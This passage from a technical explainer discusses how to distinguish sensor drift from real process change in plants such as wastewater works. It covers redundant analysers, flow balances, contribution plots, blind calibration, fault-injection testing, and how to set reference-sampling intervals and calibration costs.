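The method suits an array of sensors because the network can rely on directions that drift less. With a single ammonium analyser, the drift and the useful signal lie in the same direction, so a strong penalty would teach the policy to ignore ammonium. Landers found a related problem when predicting carbon monoxide from air-quality sensors. Drift directions estimated from all the inputs made the predictions worse, and removing the main direction that predicted carbon monoxide fixed this.

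Landers also proposes a monitoring score, the squared speed at which the average input moves multiplied by the squared slope of the model in that direction. Averaged over two or three periods, the score had a correlation of 0.31 to 0.35 with the size of the next change in loss on two other datasets, one on air quality and one on electricity demand. Landers presents it as a diagnostic, not an optimal alarm. Because the speed is calculated from the difference between consecutive periods, a steadily drifting ammonium sensor would produce about the same score in the first month of drift as in the sixth, when the error is many times larger.

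## Can sensor drift be told apart from a real slow change in the process?

One sensor's readings can't show whether the sensor is drifting or the process is slowly changing. In simulations by Klymenko, software that used one signal correctly attributed only 2 of the 207 sensor drifts it detected to the sensor. When it also had a signal that measured how fast the process was changing, it got 198 of 213 right. Telling the two apart requires extra information, such as a second instrument, a physical balance or a model of how each cause affects the plant.

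### Two histories with the same readings

A reading is the true value plus an error, so many combinations of the two give the same reading. The table shows two possible histories for the ammonium analyser, in mg/L and without instrument noise. In one, the analyser drifts downwards by 0.1 mg/L a day, and in the other it works perfectly but the ammonium load falls at that rate.

| Day | Drifting analyser: true level | Drifting analyser: error | Falling load: true level | Falling load: error | Reading in both |
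| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 10 | 29 | −1 | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| 20 | 21 | −2 | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| 30 | 25 | −3 | 22 | 0 | 22 |

No calculation on the last column can recover the others. More data doesn't help, because any sequence of readings is as probable under one history as under the other. If plant records show that fouling is four times as common as a fall in load of this size, the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of fouling both before and after anyone looks at the readings.

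Klymenko proves this for any drift the process could have produced itself. The exception is a change too fast for the process. If a pump can raise a tank's level by only 1 cm a minute, a sudden jump of 10 cm must be an instrument or data error. When Klymenko removed the check for such changes, the share of sudden sensor errors that the software attributed correctly fell from 99.1% to 0%. The check needs a realistic speed limit, though. In recordings from a water-circulation rig, the signals sometimes moved faster than the stated limit, and the software wrongly attributed 24 of the 112 real shifts it detected to the instrument.

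A speed limit can't help with the ammonium drift, which is tiny compared with the ordinary daily changes in the water.

### Redundant sensors and common drift

A second analyser in the same water would separate these two histories. Both readings fall if the load falls, but they move apart if one analyser drifts. With noise of 0.5 mg/L in each reading, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.71 mg/L, so an error of 3 mg/L is easy to see. However, the difference doesn't show which analyser is wrong.

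With three analysers, staff can compare each reading with the average of all three. The table gives these deviations in mg/L.

| Analysers reading 3 mg/L too low | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| A and B | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A majority vote among three analysers, A, B and C, finds the fault if only A drifts. If A and B drift together, the vote flags C as faulty, although C is the only one that works. If all three drift together, the vote detects no fault.

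Drift shared between sensors is a real problem in wastewater. In *Characterizing Long-term Wear and Tear of Ion-Selective pH Sensors*, Ohmura, Thürlimann and colleagues (2018) exposed 12 sensors of five types to treated urine for up to two years and checked them 47 times in solutions of known pH. All four commercial types drifted in the same direction from the start. After a year, two types had errors of about −75 mV, so they would read pH 8.3 at a true pH of 7. But apart from some failing prototypes and one type that the strong ammonium solution affected immediately, the readings of two sensors of the same type never differed by more than 16.7 mV (0.28 pH units) in that year.

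If staff had recalibrated each pair of sensors when its two readings differed by 0.1 pH units, they would have done so after 79, 127 and 309 days for three of the commercial types. By then, the individual sensors' errors had already passed 0.1 pH units.

Comparing sensors of different types was more informative. One type drifted by about −25 mV in a year and another by −75 mV, so their readings came to differ by 50 mV. If the ratio between the two drifts stayed constant, the faster sensor's error would always be 1.5 times the difference, and staff could correct its readings without removing it from the tank. But drift rates can change. When the researchers added nitrite to the urine, the drift of four sensors slowed or reversed at about the same time. Ohmura and colleagues suspect the nitrite was responsible but couldn't establish the mechanism.

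Common drift is less of a problem for some instruments. In *On-Line Testing of Calibration of Process Instrumentation Channels in Nuclear Power Plants* (1995), Hashemian describes plants that compare 10 to 40 thermometers in the reactor coolant while it is at a uniform temperature. Earlier research had found that these thermometers generally drift in random directions. If 24 of them drift independently, the error in their average is typically about a fifth of the error in a single thermometer.

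Hashemian also tested four transmitters that measured the same flow, adding artificial drift to one, two, three and then all four. The average became less accurate as each transmitter was added, and it showed no drift when all four were drifting. An empirical model and a neural network, which estimated what the transmitters should read, correctly showed all four drifting. These tests lasted about six hours, so the models had no time to become outdated. On data from a working plant, averaging did well because very few sensors had drifted much.

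### Flow balances and fault signatures

Analytical redundancy replaces the extra sensor with a calculation. Suppose 100 m³ of water an hour passes meter A and then meter B, and splits into two streams with meters C and D. If no water is stored along the way, three balances should be zero:

- Balance 1: A − B
- Balance 2: B − C − D
- Balance 3: A − C − D

The table shows how different causes change them, in m³ an hour.

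| Cause | Balance 1 | Balance 2 | Balance 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less water enters | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A reads 5 too high | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| B reads 5 too high | −5 | +5 | 0 |
| C reads 5 too high | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| D reads 5 too high | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| A leak of 5 between A and B | +5 | 0 | +5 |

A real fall in flow leaves every balance at zero, so the balances can distinguish it from drift in one meter. They can't distinguish drift in C from drift in D, or upward drift in A from a leak in the pipe after it. If A read too low, balances 1 and 3 would be negative, which a leak can't cause.

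These balances are structured residuals, each designed to be unaffected by some faults. For example, balance 3 leaves out meter B. It is the sum of the other two balances, so it adds no new evidence, but it makes the pattern easier to read.

Each balance is also a parity relation, a weighted sum of readings that is zero when everything works. If an engineer plots balance 1 horizontally and balance 2 vertically, a growing drift in A moves the point to the right, one in B moves it up and to the left, and one in C or D moves it straight down. The engineer can use the direction to narrow down the cause and the distance to estimate the size of the error. If the random noise in each meter has a standard deviation of 1 m³ an hour, balance 1 has a standard deviation of 1.4 m³ an hour, so an error of 5 m³ an hour stands out clearly.

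Energy balances work similarly with heat, and chemical balances with the substances that a reaction uses up. Bacteria need about 4.6 g of oxygen to turn 1 g of ammonium nitrogen into nitrate. A real fall of 3 mg/L in ammonium nitrogen would reduce the oxygen demand by about 14 mg per litre of water, while drift in the analyser would not change it. To use this check, the plant would have to account for the oxygen that other pollutants consume.

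In the ammonium example, the second signal provides the redundancy. Suppose the only possible causes of a falling reading are a drift in the analyser and a fall in the load, which would move both signals together. On day 30, the residual averages −3 mg/L if the analyser is drifting and about zero if the load has fallen. Choosing the more likely cause from one day's residual would be right 83% of the time, and averaging the last seven days would raise this to 99%. But the residual would look the same if the second instrument drifted upwards instead.

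### Contribution plots and smearing

After a PCA alarm, engineers often use a contribution plot to find the sensor responsible. The plot shows how much each sensor contributes to SPE, the sum of the squared differences between the sensor readings and the PCA model's reconstruction of them. When only analyser A reads 3 mg/L too low, it contributes 4 and the other two analysers contribute 1 each, so the plot correctly identifies A.

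B and C have contributions because the model uses A's faulty reading to estimate theirs. This effect, called smearing, can also make the plot point to the wrong sensor. Suppose a model of three sensors discards one direction, in which the sensors have weights of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. If the third sensor drifts, the contributions are in the ratio 4:4:1, so each healthy sensor's contribution is four times the faulty one's, however large the error grows.

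In *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring* (2008), Alcala and Qin proposed a correction. The reconstruction-based contribution (RBC) of a sensor is the largest reduction in SPE that changing only that sensor's reading could achieve:

RBCᵢ = (residual of sensor i)² / c̃ᵢᵢ

Here c̃ᵢᵢ is the fraction of a squared error in sensor i that reaches SPE. It is 2/3 for each of the three analysers, so the RBCs are 6, 1.5 and 1.5. Correcting A removes all of the SPE, while changing B or C alone removes a quarter of it.

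Alcala and Qin proved that if one sensor is faulty and every other deviation is zero, no healthy sensor has a higher RBC than the faulty one. But a healthy sensor can have an equal RBC. When the model discards only one direction, every sensor with a nonzero weight in that direction has the same RBC. In the 4:4:1 example, the RBC no longer ranks healthy sensors above the faulty one, but it doesn't identify which sensor is faulty. The ammonium pair has the same problem, since changing either signal can make the two agree.

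Identifying the faulty sensor correctly therefore requires that only one sensor is faulty, that its error is much larger than the normal variation, and that no other sensor would produce the same pattern of residuals. Alcala and Qin simulated six sensors with one faulty at a time and a fault of random size. Among the faults that the squared prediction error (SPE) detected, ordinary contributions identified the right sensor 78.3% of the time, and reconstruction-based contributions (RBCs) did so 90.9% of the time.

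Two simultaneous faults are much harder to locate. In *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control* (2013), Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues simulated equal errors in two of six sensors, and ordinary SPE contributions were right at most 7% of the time. Picking the sensors furthest from their normal averages did better overall than any of the three contribution methods tested. RBCs also fail in the three-analyser example when A and B drift together, because C has an RBC of 6 and the faulty analysers have 1.5 each.

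Cartocci and colleagues tested fault isolation on real flight data by adding a constant error to the airspeed reading, one of the 18 readings in their aircraft model. The table gives the share of samples for which the method correctly identified airspeed as the faulty reading.

| Error | SPE contributions | RBC with SPE | RBC with T², using the past second of data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 m/s | 30% | 22% | 87% |
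| 2 m/s | 29% | 65% | 99% |
| 3 m/s | 34% | 90% | 99.9% |

Small errors were hardest to isolate, which is a problem for drift because its errors start small. The test also assumed that another method had detected the fault immediately.

Cartocci and colleagues improved accuracy by combining decisions over time. They kept a score for each sensor, adding 0.01 whenever that sensor looked most suspicious and subtracting 0.005 otherwise. For an error of 0.75 m/s, this raised the share of correct decisions from about 67% to 94%. A sensor's score tends to rise if that sensor looks most suspicious more than a third of the time, so the method can correct occasional mistakes. But if smearing consistently makes a healthy sensor look most suspicious, the method makes the wrong answer look more certain.

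A contribution plot of sensors also ranks only sensors, so it will put one first even when all of them are correct and the process itself has changed. Alcala and Qin's method can include process faults as candidates, provided an engineer knows the pattern each one leaves in the measurements.

### Blind calibration of sensor networks

Blind calibration is meant to correct many sensors from their ordinary readings, without reference measurements. Balzano and Nowak developed a well-known version in 2007. It assumes the true values always lie in a known subspace, meaning they are combinations of a few fixed patterns. For example, the true temperatures at 20 thermometers in a building might be combinations of five patterns that describe how heat usually spreads.

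Let x be the true values, b the sensors' constant errors and y = x + b the readings. Let P be the operation that removes everything the patterns can produce. Then Px = 0, and so

Py = Pb

The true values disappear from the equation, leaving only the errors. But with 20 sensors and five patterns, there are only 15 independent equations for 20 unknown errors, so any set of errors that looks like one of the five patterns can't be detected.

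The three analysers' readings follow one pattern, rising or falling together, which leaves two equations for three unknown errors. An operator can't tell from the readings whether A is 3 mg/L too low or B and C are both 3 mg/L too high. Telling these cases apart requires another assumption, such as that only a few sensors drift at once or that some are known to be accurate.

Balzano and Nowak found that scale errors are easier to recover. If each sensor multiplies the true value by its own unknown factor, enough varied readings can determine the factors relative to one another, but not a multiplier common to all of them.

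The subspace assumption can also fail when the process changes. A new heater in one corner of the building could create a temperature pattern outside the original five, and the software would treat this real change as sensor error. Engineers could add the new pattern to the subspace, but the software would then miss any sensor drift that resembled it.

### Process changes that imitate drift

*On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments* (Jourdan, Sen and colleagues, 2021) lists many slow changes that occur alongside sensor drift in factories, including machine wear, new materials, changes in earlier production steps, and the seasons. It also notes that the three-year gas-sensor dataset, which Landers used too, contains the effects of both sensor ageing and outside influences.

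These changes can be mistaken for drift because they alter the relationships that redundancy checks rely on. As a catalyst decays, a reactor converts less material under the same conditions, so the residual of a model fitted to fresh catalyst slowly grows. In winter, cold water slows the bacteria that remove ammonium, which changes the relation between air flow and ammonium even if every instrument works.

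A change in operating conditions can sometimes distinguish sensor drift from a real process change, such as fouling in a heat exchanger. Suppose a hot stream enters 60 °C above the cooling water's temperature and normally leaves 30 °C above it. Deposits on the metal then reduce heat transfer, and the stream leaves 33 °C above it. Without deposits, an outlet thermometer that reads 3 °C too high would give the same reading. The table shows what happens if the stream later enters only 30 °C above the cooling water's temperature, with the same flows.

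| Condition | Outlet reading with 60 °C at the inlet | Outlet reading with 30 °C at the inlet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy | 30 °C | 15 °C |
| Fouled exchanger | 33 °C | 16.5 °C |
| Thermometer 3 °C too high | 33 °C | 18 °C |

Halving the inlet temperature difference halves the effect of fouling but leaves the thermometer's error unchanged. In a plant that always runs at one operating point, the two would be impossible to tell apart. This test also assumes that the sensor error is constant. A thermometer that made the outlet difference look 10% larger than it was would match the fouled exchanger in both columns.

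### When a controller holds the reading steady

Feedback control can hide a real process change as well as sensor drift, and either one then shows up in the actuator, the device that the controller adjusts. Suppose again that the ammonium analyser is inside an aerated tank and the controller holds its average reading at 5 mg/L.

| Cause | Average reading | True average | Air flow | Load measured upstream |
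| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analyser reads 3 mg/L too low | 5 | 8 | Lower | Unchanged |
| Load falls | 5 | 5 | Lower | Lower |
| Analyser reads 3 mg/L too high | 5 | 2 | Higher | Unchanged |
| Cold water slows the bacteria | 5 | 5 | Higher | Unchanged |

Air flow alone can't show whether the sensor has drifted or the process has changed. Measuring the upstream load is enough to tell the two apart when air flow falls, but when it rises, operators also need the water temperature and a model of how temperature affects the bacteria.

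Confusing sensor drift with a real process change can be expensive. If a controller raises a reactor's temperature to keep conversion steady, staff may use that temperature to judge when to replace the catalyst. If the conversion analyser starts to read low, the controller also raises the temperature, and staff might replace good catalyst.

Li, Alcala and colleagues point out in *Generalized Reconstruction-Based Contributions for Output-Relevant Fault Diagnosis* that many PCA alarms aren't followed by worse product quality, partly because controllers compensate for the disturbance. Focusing on changes that affect quality is therefore reasonable, unless the drifting sensor is the one that measures quality.

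### Tests with both sensor and process changes

Klymenko's simulations included real trends and sensor drifts with the same range of slopes, so the software couldn't tell them apart by speed. With one signal, it attributed 176 of the 207 detected drifts to the process, left 28 undecided and classified one as a data-transmission error.

The successful version added up the measured rates of change to predict the current level. If the process really changes, the prediction changes with it. If the sensor drifts, the gap between reading and prediction grows in proportion to time, while the random error in the sum grows only with the square root of time. In theory, drift therefore becomes easier to detect the longer it continues.

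A small constant error in the rate signal would make this fail over longer periods, because the error also adds up to a ramp. For example, an error of 0.1 mg/L a day in a measured rate of change would look exactly like the ammonium drift. Klymenko's simulated rate signal had random noise but no constant error, and the drifts grew for at most five minutes. The 93% success rate is therefore good evidence that the extra signal helps with fast drifts, but weak evidence that it helps with fouling over months.

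Eydam and colleagues address plants in which sensor drift and real process change occur at once. Their method represents the direction in which each cause moves the measurements as a vector, then splits an observed change into components along those vectors. Suppose the ammonium reading has fallen by 4.5 mg/L and the second signal by the equivalent of 1.5 mg/L. If a change in load moves both equally and analyser drift moves only the first, the load must have fallen by 1.5 mg/L and the analyser must read 3 mg/L too low.

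If the second instrument can drift too, the load may instead have stayed the same while the instruments drifted by 4.5 and 1.5 mg/L. Telling three possible causes apart requires at least three measurements, and no cause's vector can be a combination of the others. Eydam and colleagues get extra measurements from diagnostic data that modern instruments already record, such as the signal-to-noise ratio.

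They tried this on a control valve in a working chemical plant, using density, temperature, measurement gain and signal-to-noise ratio. The candidate causes were gas bubbles or solids disturbing the flow measurement, and a real rise or fall in the fluid's density. Gas bubbles and lower density appeared separately in the data, and the method attributed some other points to combinations of causes. The trial shows that the method can run on plant data, but the paper doesn't report how often it identifies the correct cause. The method also requires a steady process with a fixed setpoint, which Eydam and colleagues say most chemical plants don't have.

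## How can a plant measure what its own detectors would miss?

A plant can add artificial drifts to its own healthy records and record the sensor's error when each detector first raises an alarm. If that error is larger than the controller can tolerate, staff have to find the drift another way, usually by comparing the sensor with laboratory samples. In the ammonium example, a CUSUM raises its alarm when the analyser reads about 2 mg/L too low. If the controller can tolerate only 1.5 mg/L, the plant needs a reference sample at least every 15 days.

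### Adding faults to recorded data

The test has six steps:

1. Choose records from periods when the sensors were healthy, and keep them separate from the detector's training data.
2. Run the detector on these records at the threshold the plant really uses, and count the false alarms per month.
3. Add a ramp to one sensor's raw readings, before any filtering. Repeat this with several slopes, in both directions and from many starting dates.
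4. Replace the readings with a plausible stuck value, such as the last reading, the average or the controller's setpoint.
5. Record the delay and the sensor's error at the first alarm. Count runs without an alarm separately.
6. Repeat the test for every sensor that the controller relies on.

Comparing each run with the unaltered records shows which alarms the fault caused. If an alarm comes at the same moment in both, the detector would have raised it anyway.

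The test needs ramps with several slopes because the error at the alarm depends on the drift rate. On the ammonium residual, the EWMA chart alarms at an error of about 0.7 mg/L when the drift is 0.01 mg/L a day, and at 1.7 mg/L when it is 0.1 mg/L a day. At 0.5 mg/L a day, the alarm would come after about six days, with an error of 3 mg/L. A constant offset can't replace the ramps, although some benchmarks, including the one by Windmann and colleagues, label it "drift".

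Tests on simulated signals can greatly overstate how well a detector works. Klymenko added the same types of fault to simulated signals and to recordings from a water-circulation rig. The software detected 96.3% of the faults in the simulated signals but only 80.8% of those in the recordings, and false alarms rose from 0.22 to 3.6 an hour. Detection of stuck values fell from 99.6% to 62.5%, because the software had turned off its check for repeated values on two sensors whose readings change in coarse steps.

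Measuring a low false alarm rate takes a lot of data. If a detector raises no false alarms in a year of healthy records, the true rate could still be as high as one every four months (the upper end of a 95% confidence range).

Records from a healthy sensor may also be hard to find. Ohmura and colleagues, whose commercial pH sensors drifted from the start, warn against assuming that a fault-free history exists. Samuelsson (2021), in *Sensor Fault Detection and Process Monitoring in Water Resource Recovery Facilities*, suggests using maintenance records to identify when a sensor worked normally. For the ammonium analyser, these periods could be the first few days after each cleaning.

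### Detection rates by fault size

An overall AUROC can't show whether an alarm comes in time. Suppose a detector averages the ammonium residual over seven days and checks the average once a week for a downward drift. Lengthening the test ramp, with nothing else changed, raises the detector's AUROC from 0.79 when the ramp ends at 1.5 mg/L to 0.89 at 3 mg/L and 0.96 at 9 mg/L.

The table instead gives the chance that one weekly check detects an error of a given size, for three alarm thresholds.

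| Average error during the week | One false alarm in 10 weeks | One in 2 years | One in 19 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 mg/L | 33% | 7% | 1% |
| 1.0 mg/L | 66% | 26% | 8% |
| 1.5 mg/L | 90% | 59% | 29% |
| 2.0 mg/L | 98% | 86% | 62% |
| 3.0 mg/L | Over 99% | Over 99% | 98% |

An engineer can find the controller's tolerance in the first column and see how many false alarms the plant would have to accept to detect an error of that size.

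The table is a detection surface, which gives the detection rate for each fault size and false alarm rate. *A Three-Dimensional Receiver Operator Characteristic Surface Diagnostic Metric* (Simon, 2010) proposed a similar surface for aircraft engines, but with detection delay in place of fault size. For a steady drift, an engineer can convert the delay into the size of the error by multiplying it by the drift rate.

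In Simon's simulations, the best detector depended on how many measurements were available after a fault. The detector without averaging did best with one measurement, while the one that averaged most heavily did best with eleven. Simon also warns that a detector with a better overall score can do worse at the low false alarm rates that machinery operators need. The simulated faults were all sudden and then stayed constant, so the study doesn't show how the detectors would rank on slow drift.

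### Repeating the test with the controller running

Replayed data are seriously limited because the controller's recorded actions were responses to the original readings. If an engineer subtracts 3 mg/L from old ammonium readings, the recorded air flow doesn't change. In a working plant, the controller would respond to the lower readings by supplying less air, and the true ammonium level might rise, which would change later readings.

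The engineer therefore has to repeat the test in a simulation that feeds the altered readings to the policy. The simulation also records the true ammonium level, which the plant's data can't provide. *Performance Evaluation of Fault Detection Methods for Wastewater Treatment Processes* (Corominas, Villez and colleagues, 2010) uses simulation because nobody can know the true values a real sensor should report over a long period.

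One study simulated a plant for 609 days and added sudden shifts to its oxygen sensors. When the controller used the faulty sensor, feedback hid each fault except for sharp changes in the reading at its start and end. Charts of the air supply detected these faults best. Slow drift wouldn't cause even those sharp changes, so a plant should monitor the controller's actions as well as its inputs.

Corominas and colleagues scored the detectors with larger penalties for later detection. They also penalized alarms that stopped while the fault continued, since operators may lose trust in such alarms. The ordinary EWMA chart missed few faults in two of the tests but raised many false alarms. A later study, *Comparing statistical process control charts for fault detection in wastewater treatment*, tested drifts of several sizes with a controller running. The EWMA chart performed best on these drifts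 and raised few false alarms.

The same simulation can measure how much sensor error the controller tolerates. An engineer adds constant errors of different sizes and finds where energy use or water quality passes its limit. Samuelsson did this with a model of a Stockholm plant whose controller kept ammonium at 1 mg/L. When the ammonium sensor read 1 mg/L too high, the energy efficiency of ammonium removal fell by about 25%, which is more than such a controller normally saves. The false reading made the controller push the true concentration toward zero, which takes a lot of air.

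Errors in the other direction improved energy efficiency but let more ammonium through. The error a plant can tolerate therefore depends on its direction and on what the operators want to protect. Samuelsson's figure also doesn't apply to plants with a much higher ammonium setpoint, where an error of 1 mg/L is a smaller share of the setpoint.

### How often to take a reference sample

Suppose the simulation shows that the ammonium policy can tolerate an error of 1.5 mg/L. The longest safe interval between checks is then

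interval = tolerance / drift rate = 1.5 / 0.1 = 15 days

This assumes that each check leaves the analyser perfectly accurate, but the laboratory result and the analyser's reading both contain random error. If each has a standard deviation of 0.5 mg/L, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.71 mg/L. Staff who adjust the analyser to match a single sample may therefore leave it wrong by that much, which is as much as it drifts in a week. Averaging four pairs of samples and readings halves this error.

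The table shows how the interval shrinks if the plant wants to be 95% sure of staying within the tolerance.

| Assumptions | Longest interval |
| --- | --- |
| Perfect reference, drift of exactly 0.1 mg/L a day | 15 days |
| Four pairs per check, same drift | 9 days |
| Four pairs per check, drift rate uncertain by 0.03 mg/L a day (standard deviation) | 8 days |
| One pair per check, drift of exactly 0.1 mg/L a day | 3 days |

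Real drift rates also change over time. Ohmura and colleagues found that a straight ramp described the drift of most of their pH sensors poorly, and that a model in which the drift rate wanders at random fitted much better. They suggest updating this model after each check and scheduling the next check before the predicted range of errors exceeds the tolerance.

A detector is still useful between samples. If fouling suddenly sped up to 0.5 mg/L a day, the error would reach 7.5 mg/L by the end of a 15-day interval, but the EWMA would raise an alarm at about 3 mg/L. For a regularly cleaned analyser that drifts by 0.01 mg/L a day, the alarm at 0.7 mg/L usually comes well before the error reaches the tolerance. A plant with such an analyser could sample less often if it has good evidence that the drift stays slow.

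### What calibration records show

Calibration records can supply realistic slopes for the ramp test. Technicians write down the "as-found" reading before they adjust an instrument and the "as-left" reading afterwards. Coble, Meyer and colleagues (2012), in *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension*, give the formula that nuclear plants use:

drift = (as-found − previous as-left) / span × 100%

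For example, a pressure transmitter with a span of 0.793 V gave 0.994 V after one calibration and 0.992 V before the next, about 17 months later, a drift of −0.25% of its span. If technicians adjust an instrument without recording the as-found value, the plant loses this measurement of drift. *Practical procedures for sensor quality assessment* notes that most utilities check their sensors in a much less structured way than they check their laboratory measurements.

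The records also show how often instruments are out of tolerance:

- At nuclear plants, 5–10% of the sensors needed adjustment when technicians checked them, according to Coble and colleagues.
- At a drug factory in New Jersey, about 400 of 2,400 scheduled calibrations a month (17%) found an instrument out of tolerance. Pharma Manufacturing's *Don't Drift out of Control* (2008) reports these figures.
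- Wastewater analysers for nitrate, phosphate and ammonium, along with sensors for suspended solids, had a systematic error 5–15% of the time in a 19-month dataset. Thomann (2008), in *Quality evaluation methods for wastewater treatment plant data*, measured this by plotting the instruments' accuracy on control charts.

The last figure is a share of time, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two. All three suggest that most instruments are healthy at any given moment, but they don't show how long the faulty ones had been wrong. An instrument that fails a check may have been out of tolerance for almost the whole time since its last check.

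Thomann's charts also show how imprecise comparisons with a reference can be. The normal range for ammonium was ±83% of the reference value, compared with 12–17% for nitrate. At 1 mg/L of ammonium, a difference of 0.8 mg/L would therefore fall within the normal range.

Plants check their sensors at widely varying intervals. Ohmura and colleagues describe maintenance every week or two as current practice, but say that unstaffed plants may be able to afford only one visit a year. In-Situ's *Ammonium ISE Sensor Calibration Intervals*, a case study from a sensor manufacturer, reports that utilities commonly calibrate every four weeks. After four weeks, the uncleaned ammonium analyser would be wrong by 2.8 mg/L, almost twice the tolerance.

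### Comparing two different instruments

The drug-factory article recommends replacing routine calibration with two instruments of different types and a control chart of the difference between their readings. The plant would then identify the faulty instrument as the one whose standard deviation had changed.

The evidence for this is weak. The author, who worked for Siemens, tested the idea on 1,000 pairs of random numbers and imitated drift by making one instrument's noise 20% larger halfway through. This also shifted the instrument's average slightly, but the shift wasn't gradual. A slow drift barely changes an instrument's standard deviation, so staff would still need a reference sample to find out which of two ammonium analysers was wrong.

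### Weighing the costs

Checking every instrument is expensive when few need it. Coble and colleagues put the cost of calibrating one instrument at a nuclear plant at $3,000 to $6,000. If 5–10% of the sensors need adjustment, the plant spends $30,000 to $120,000 to find each one. Calibration can also damage healthy instruments, for example through pressure surges, or leave valves in the wrong position.

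Discovering drift late can do more harm than a false alarm. A drug factory may have to review everything it has made since the instrument's last good calibration. The PHM Society's contest scored aircraft missions with a similar imbalance. An unnecessary abort lost the mission, while continuing when the right decision was to abort lost both the mission and the aircraft.

A false alarm wastes much less effort if staff respond with a reference sample instead of recalibrating immediately. *An efficient monitoring concept with control charts for on-line sensors* (Thomann, Rieger and colleagues, 2002) reduces the sampling effort by using two alarm levels. In the ammonium example, staff could take one sample after an alarm and stop if the analyser reads less than 0.34 mg/L below the reference value. Otherwise they would take three more and recalibrate if the average difference exceeds 0.92 mg/L.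 This procedure would catch an error of 1.5 mg/L at least 90% of the time and lead staff to recalibrate a healthy analyser less than 1% of the time. A healthy analyser would need about two samples on average.

The cost of routine checks also affects how often they are worthwhile. Suppose each check costs C, and each mg/L of error costs the plant a dollars a day. With a drift rate r and an interval of T days, the average daily cost is C/T + arT/2, which is lowest when

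T = √(2C/(ar))

If a check costs $200 and each mg/L of error costs $20 a day, checking every 14 days is cheapest. But if staff take four pairs per check, the plant would need to check every eight or nine days to stay within the tolerance.
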